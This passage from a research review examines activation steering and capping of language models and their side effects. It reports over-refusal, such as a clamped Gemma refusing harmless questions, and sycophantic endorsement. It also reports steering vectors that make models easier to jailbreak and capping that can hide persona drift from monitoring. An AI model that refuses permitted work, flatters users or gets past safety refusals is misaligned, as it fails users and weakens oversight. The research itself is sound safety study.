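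Tests of steering therefore need measures of conduct that don't use the steered direction. The most convincing one in these studies is the honesty score, because each scenario came with a list of facts that the model had to disclose, and leaving one out counted as dishonest. A judge who knows the facts is less likely to be misled by a sincere tone. The measures of repetition are also fairly objective. A sentence counted as reused if its embedding similarity to a sentence from an earlier turn was above 0.8. The researchers also reported results for unsteered conversations, since repetition rises in those too.

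Scores for fluency and compassion are more subjective. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 single replies. These ratings put five methods in the same order as the model judge's scores did, although the model gave lower scores for fluency. That supports using a model to rank methods, at least on single replies.

Some harm is visible only over a whole conversation. One offer to listen without judgment is kind, but ten of them with no mention of friends or family can leave a lonely person more isolated. Judges who see only the latest four messages, as in the ADHD study, could miss that pattern. *Memory Inception* (2026), a study of steering through a model's cache, has a judge score every reply and then the entire conversation. It also tests steering after a long history written in the opposite style, so the steering has to overcome the influence of the earlier text. A similar test could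 start with a dozen drifted replies to a lonely user and measure how soon the model mentions someone else to talk to.

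## Effects on ordinary use

Most ability tests in steering studies use questions with right answers. People also use chatbots to write fiction, to talk through a bad day or to ask what a chatbot is, and steering can change those replies without lowering a benchmark score. Fixed vectors have made models answer harmful requests more often at strengths that barely affected their general knowledge. Capping the Assistant Axis did not measurably harm the abilities that Lu and colleagues tested, but no known study has systematically tested a capped model on fiction or on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

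The table shows where tests exist. Its last column includes the two boundary methods of Herbster and colleagues.

| Kind of use | Fixed vector | Clamp or cap | Conditional steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested role-play | Harmless roles only when steering away from the assistant | One replayed conversation | One game with secret roles |
| Fiction | Pooled with other kinds of prompt | No known test | No known test |
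| Warmth and emotional support | Compassion over ten turns, quality of advice | EQ-Bench, two replayed conversations | Compassion over ten turns |
| The model's own nature | Only when steering away from the assistant | One replayed conversation | No known test |
| Harmless requests | Refusal vectors | Refusal features | Refusal vectors |

### Role-play and fiction

The main evidence about role-play under a cap is a single conversation in which the capped Qwen still played a broker of inside information but declined to give unethical advice. That isn't enough to show whether the cap made the character duller. Writing a villain for a novel would be a better test, because the user would be asking for unpleasant lines.

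There is reason to expect that steering a model toward its assistant persona will make it somewhat worse at creative writing and playing characters. In Qwen, the traits that Lu and colleagues found at the end of the axis farthest from the assistant included enigmatic, subversive and dramatic, and many good fictional characters have these traits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines a feature that is most active at the start of an assistant's reply. GPT-5 described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when the researchers steered this feature down, and as clear and neutral when they steered it up.

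Danilov and colleagues found that some narrative features could push a model toward storytelling or back toward the assistant persona, even though they were almost inactive in its ordinary assistant replies. Checking which features are active in those replies therefore wouldn't show everything steering might do to a story.

Unsteered models already limit the characters they play. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed forty stories from books and scripts, with six models playing the characters. The personas stayed recognizable, but the plots moved away from the originals. When a persona called for behavior unlike the model's default, the default limited what the character did. A test of how steering affects fiction should therefore score characters' choices as well as their speech.

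*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* comes closest to testing fixed vectors on fiction. Its 96 prompts included 16 creative requests, such as a scene in which an astronaut finds something unexpected in the cabin. But the researchers pooled the results from all six kinds of prompt, so their main results don't show whether steering harmed stories more than code.

The same study describes a method for predicting side effects without steering the model. The method estimates how a vector will spread through later layers, then uses probes to predict whether each behavior will become stronger or weaker. It predicted the direction correctly for 68% to 78% of the large side effects it flagged. Guessing would be right half the time, so the method could help an operator decide what to test but couldn't replace the tests.

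### Warmth and emotional support

Lu and colleagues tested the soft skills of capped models only with EQ-Bench, in which a model rates how strongly characters in a dialogue feel particular emotions. Scores stayed stable, but this is only weak evidence that capped models remain warm, because a model can read emotions accurately and still be cold to someone who describes their own.

User ratings can also be misleading. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes comforting people from endorsing their interpretation of events or their moral judgment of others. Both can come in the same warm language, so they are hard to tell apart by tone. If a cap stopped a model from endorsing a lonely user's grievances, the user might rate it lower even though the replies had improved.

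*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured the advice itself and found that steering a model toward a better character did not always improve it. Steering a model away from sycophancy raised the rate of warranted pushback from 16% to only 20%. A direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised that rate to 39%, but also raised unwarranted pushback from 1% to 5%. Another vector raised the share of replies in a "Healer" persona from 40% to 53%. A vector meant to make a second model more stoic failed to do so and lowered the judged quality of its advice.

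Steering restored a caring manner in the ten-turn compassion test described earlier, but it used vectors that pointed toward compassion. The assistant end of the Assistant Axis is closer to a consultant or an analyst, so steering toward it could make a model less warm.

A conditional method can apply almost no steering on factual questions. *PERSONA* reports that its system predicted personality adjustments near zero on MMLU. This result doesn't show whether the system's adjustments would be appropriate when a user is upset.

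### Refusing harmless requests

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several refusal directions and found that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together as steering strength increased. Some directions took effect at lower strengths than others, but weaker steering did not remove the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

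Clamping had this side effect in Phi-3 Mini, as described earlier, and also in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) clamped 250 refusal features in Gemma to their average values on prompts of the kind the model refuses. With one set of features the model refused 8 of 50 harmless questions, and with another it refused 7. In one reply, the steered model declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language was "potentially dangerous". Clamping random features by a matching amount caused no refusals in 150 trials.

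Conditional steering largely avoided this problem in the CAST experiments, at least on familiar prompts.

The Assistant Axis differs from these directions, which all came from refusals. In tests by Lu and colleagues, steering toward the assistant raised refusals only slightly, but those tests used harmful requests. Their results don't show whether a capped model would refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. This would take little work to test, because other researchers have already published sets of such questions.

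### Loss of safety

Steering can also make a model refuse too little, even when the vector has nothing to do with safety. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that several open models always refused without steering. Adding a random vector raised the rate of harmful answers to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. Steering with features for harmless concepts, such as the Portuguese language, had comparable effects.

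At the steering strength Korznikov and colleagues used for most of their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the model's MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1%, so a standard ability test would have missed the problem. Developers also can't rely on a list of dangerous features, because a feature that weakened refusal of one request often had no effect on others.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors that a developer might use for good reasons. One made models more willing to answer ordinary requests, cutting Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%. Another made models produce valid JSON, a structured data format, more often. Both made the models easier to jailbreak, and some attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Xiong and colleagues think that steering makes a model less likely to begin its reply with a refusal, and that a model that begins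 by complying tends to keep complying.

The JSON method is a clamp, although Xiong and colleagues don't call it one. It sets each activation's projection to the average the model produces when told to write JSON. Setting a projection precisely therefore doesn't prevent damage to safety.

Researchers disagree to some extent about the cause. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for behaviors such as sycophancy on six models. Steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others. In five of the models, the vectors' overlap with the direction that controls refusal explained at least 85% of the variation in their effect on one kind of attack. But removing the overlapping part typically reduced the changes in jailbreak success by only 15% to 25%.

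Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no overlap between their harmful features and a refusal direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* likewise reports that similarity to the refusal direction did not predict how much a vector raised refusal. These results can partly be reconciled. Vectors for broad behaviors can overlap a lot with the refusal direction and have large effects, while random vectors overlap with it very little and have smaller effects through some other mechanism. Either way, low overlap is not evidence that a vector is safe.

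The Assistant Axis probably has a better effect on safety, since steering toward it reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks. But those attacks work by changing the persona, and the safety studies above did not test the axis or a cap on it, so it is unclear how either would affect other attacks.

### Training models to tolerate steering

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) introduced KL-then-steer, a method meant to keep the benefit of steering without the damage. It trains a model to answer ordinary requests normally while it is being steered. During training, the researchers added vectors for assorted concepts to Llama 2 7B and penalized the KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, between its next-token predictions and those of the original, unsteered model. The training used almost entirely ordinary requests, and vectors still worked on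 jailbreaks afterward, though the penalty could have made the model ignore steering altogether.

The researchers measured ordinary quality with MT-Bench, 80 multi-turn questions on subjects including role-play, mathematics and coding, which GPT-4 scored out of 10.

| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks that succeeded | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 20.3% | 6.53 |
| Original | Moderate | 19.3% | 6.05 |
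| Original | Strong | 17.6% | 4.67 |
| Trained | Moderate | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| Trained | Strong | 17.6% | 5.17 |

The training recovered about four fifths of the quality lost with moderate steering, but only about a quarter of that lost with strong steering. Steering did little against these jailbreaks. The paper's headline claim is a 44% reduction for a version that also had safety fine-tuning, but its results table shows a fall of about a third for that version, from 20.3% to 13.5%.

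Stickland and colleagues also tried steering only on prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. When the classifier was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, the original model did about as well as the trained model with constant steering. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of the MT-Bench questions, while a probe inside the model, which needs much less compute, wrongly flagged 20% of them. A good classifier may therefore make this kind of training unnecessary, although training still helps when the classifier flags a prompt by mistake.

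Later work has tried to correct the vector instead of the model. Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the part of the vector that overlaps with refusal. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the whole vector so that it has its usual effect on later layers for one set of prompts and almost no effect for another. Qwen2.5 7B fully answered 56% of harmless but alarming requests without steering, 38% with an ordinary refusal vector, and 61% with the corrected vector.

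However, the corrected vector lost most of the safety benefit. The original vector reduced harmful answers from 32.5% to 14.1%, while the corrected one reduced them only to 27.5%. The procedure also has to be repeated for every new vector. No known study has applied either approach to the Assistant Axis.

### Disagreement over wanted departures

The main reason for firm limits is to protect vulnerable users. Lu and colleagues are especially concerned about conversations that go wrong because of their content, even though the user isn't trying to provoke the model. The people who confided in Qwen and Llama did not ask for a companion that would encourage them to withdraw from everyone else. They may also struggle to notice the problem, because harmful endorsement can sound kind. Slightly flatter short stories are worth accepting in exchange for a model that detects when someone is talking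 about suicide.

But a cap cannot distinguish these users from people who want something unusual. In *Activation Capping*, the blogger uday argues that the method strips a model "of its creative soul". The post offers no measurements, but Lu and colleagues' own data give the objection some support, because requests for an author's voice lower the projection, as emotional disclosures do. A threshold set for English would also alter normal replies in the other languages that Yoo and colleagues tested, even when the user has asked for nothing unusual.

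One possible reply is that a cap can limit what a character does without removing the character, as with the broker. *ANIMASK* supports this distinction, since its personas stayed present while the models' defaults constrained their behavior. That would reassure someone who wants a cheerful pirate to explain algebra, but not a novelist whose plot requires a character to commit murder.

Another objection is that steering covers up a model's state without changing it. An experiment in *Where is the Mind?* is evidence against the simplest version of this objection. The researchers took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious, and edited the stored keys and values for its earlier replies along the Assistant Axis, leaving the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language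 model with it. On 12 further questions, a judge's score for the conscious-seeming persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

The edit therefore changed something the model used to produce its later answers. But the score did not fall to zero, and the experiment covered one conversation in one model. The results on advice also show that changing a persona can leave the quality of its judgment much the same.

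The objection is more convincing for monitoring. Lu and colleagues suggest using the projection as a real-time warning that a model is drifting. Measuring the projection after capping would not reveal this drift. An operator could avoid this problem by recording the projection before each correction and using the size of the correction as the warning.

Answers to questions about a model's own nature are harder to assess because nobody knows the right answers. A capped model that speaks cautiously about consciousness might be more accurate or just more restrained. Lu and colleagues prefer nuanced answers to flat denial, and think the uncapped Qwen was flattering the user's beliefs rather than seriously considering whether it was conscious.

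*Where is the Mind?* discusses a view on which a change of persona during a conversation replaces one mind with another. On that view, a cap would help determine which mind takes part in the conversation. The paper does not settle whether the view is correct. It also argues that personas matter for AI welfare because they have fairly coherent values.

Much of the practical disagreement arises because people have different users in mind, and a single setting is unlikely to suit all users. A service for people in distress has good reason to use a firm cap. A fiction-writing tool could use a looser cap and rely on separate checks for signs that the user is at risk.

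### Costs and deployment

Every form of steering requires access to the model's activations. The model's developer has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open model. A company that pays to use a closed model can normally change only the text it sends, unless the provider offers steering.

Fixed vectors and caps add a trivial amount of arithmetic. An activation in Qwen 3 32B has 5,120 numbers, so adding a vector at one layer takes 5,120 additions per token. Capping also requires measuring the projection, and doing this at eight layers takes about 160,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 65 billion for the model itself. Fitting the edit into heavily optimized software is probably the larger burden.

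The overhead of conditional steering depends on the trigger. A probe on activations the model has already computed adds almost none. Stickland and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 as a trigger, which roughly doubled the number of parameters they had to keep in memory, though it would add proportionally much less to a large model. A trigger that has to read a finished draft is even slower.

Steering can be set separately for each user. Stickland and colleagues point out that a server can process several requests together and add a different vector, at a different strength, to each. The same should be possible with caps, including a separate threshold for each language.

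Services often process a long system prompt once and reuse the cached keys and values for many users. If a fixed vector acts on every token, steered and unsteered users can't share all of that cache. A cap changes the cache only where the prompt's projections fall below the threshold, and only above the first capped layer. In Qwen, where the cap starts at layer 46 of 64, most of the cache would stay the same. Steering only the model's replies would leave the shared prompt's cache unchanged, but this was much less effective in the honesty tests described earlier.

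*Where is the Mind?* explains that when a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the stored context by processing the transcript again. To preserve the earlier steering, it must apply the same vector or cap to the same tokens. For conditional steering, it also needs a record of which replies were steered.

Lu and colleagues call the use of activation capping in production an open challenge. A public research demo from Anthropic and Neuronpedia lets anyone compare a capped Llama 3.3 70B with the default model. Golden Gate Claude was also public, but it was meant to show what clamping a feature does. Korznikov and colleagues describe a public interface for steering a production model, which let users choose the features. No developer in these cases said that it uses steering to hold the assistant persona in a commercial product, though a developer could do so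 without announcing it.
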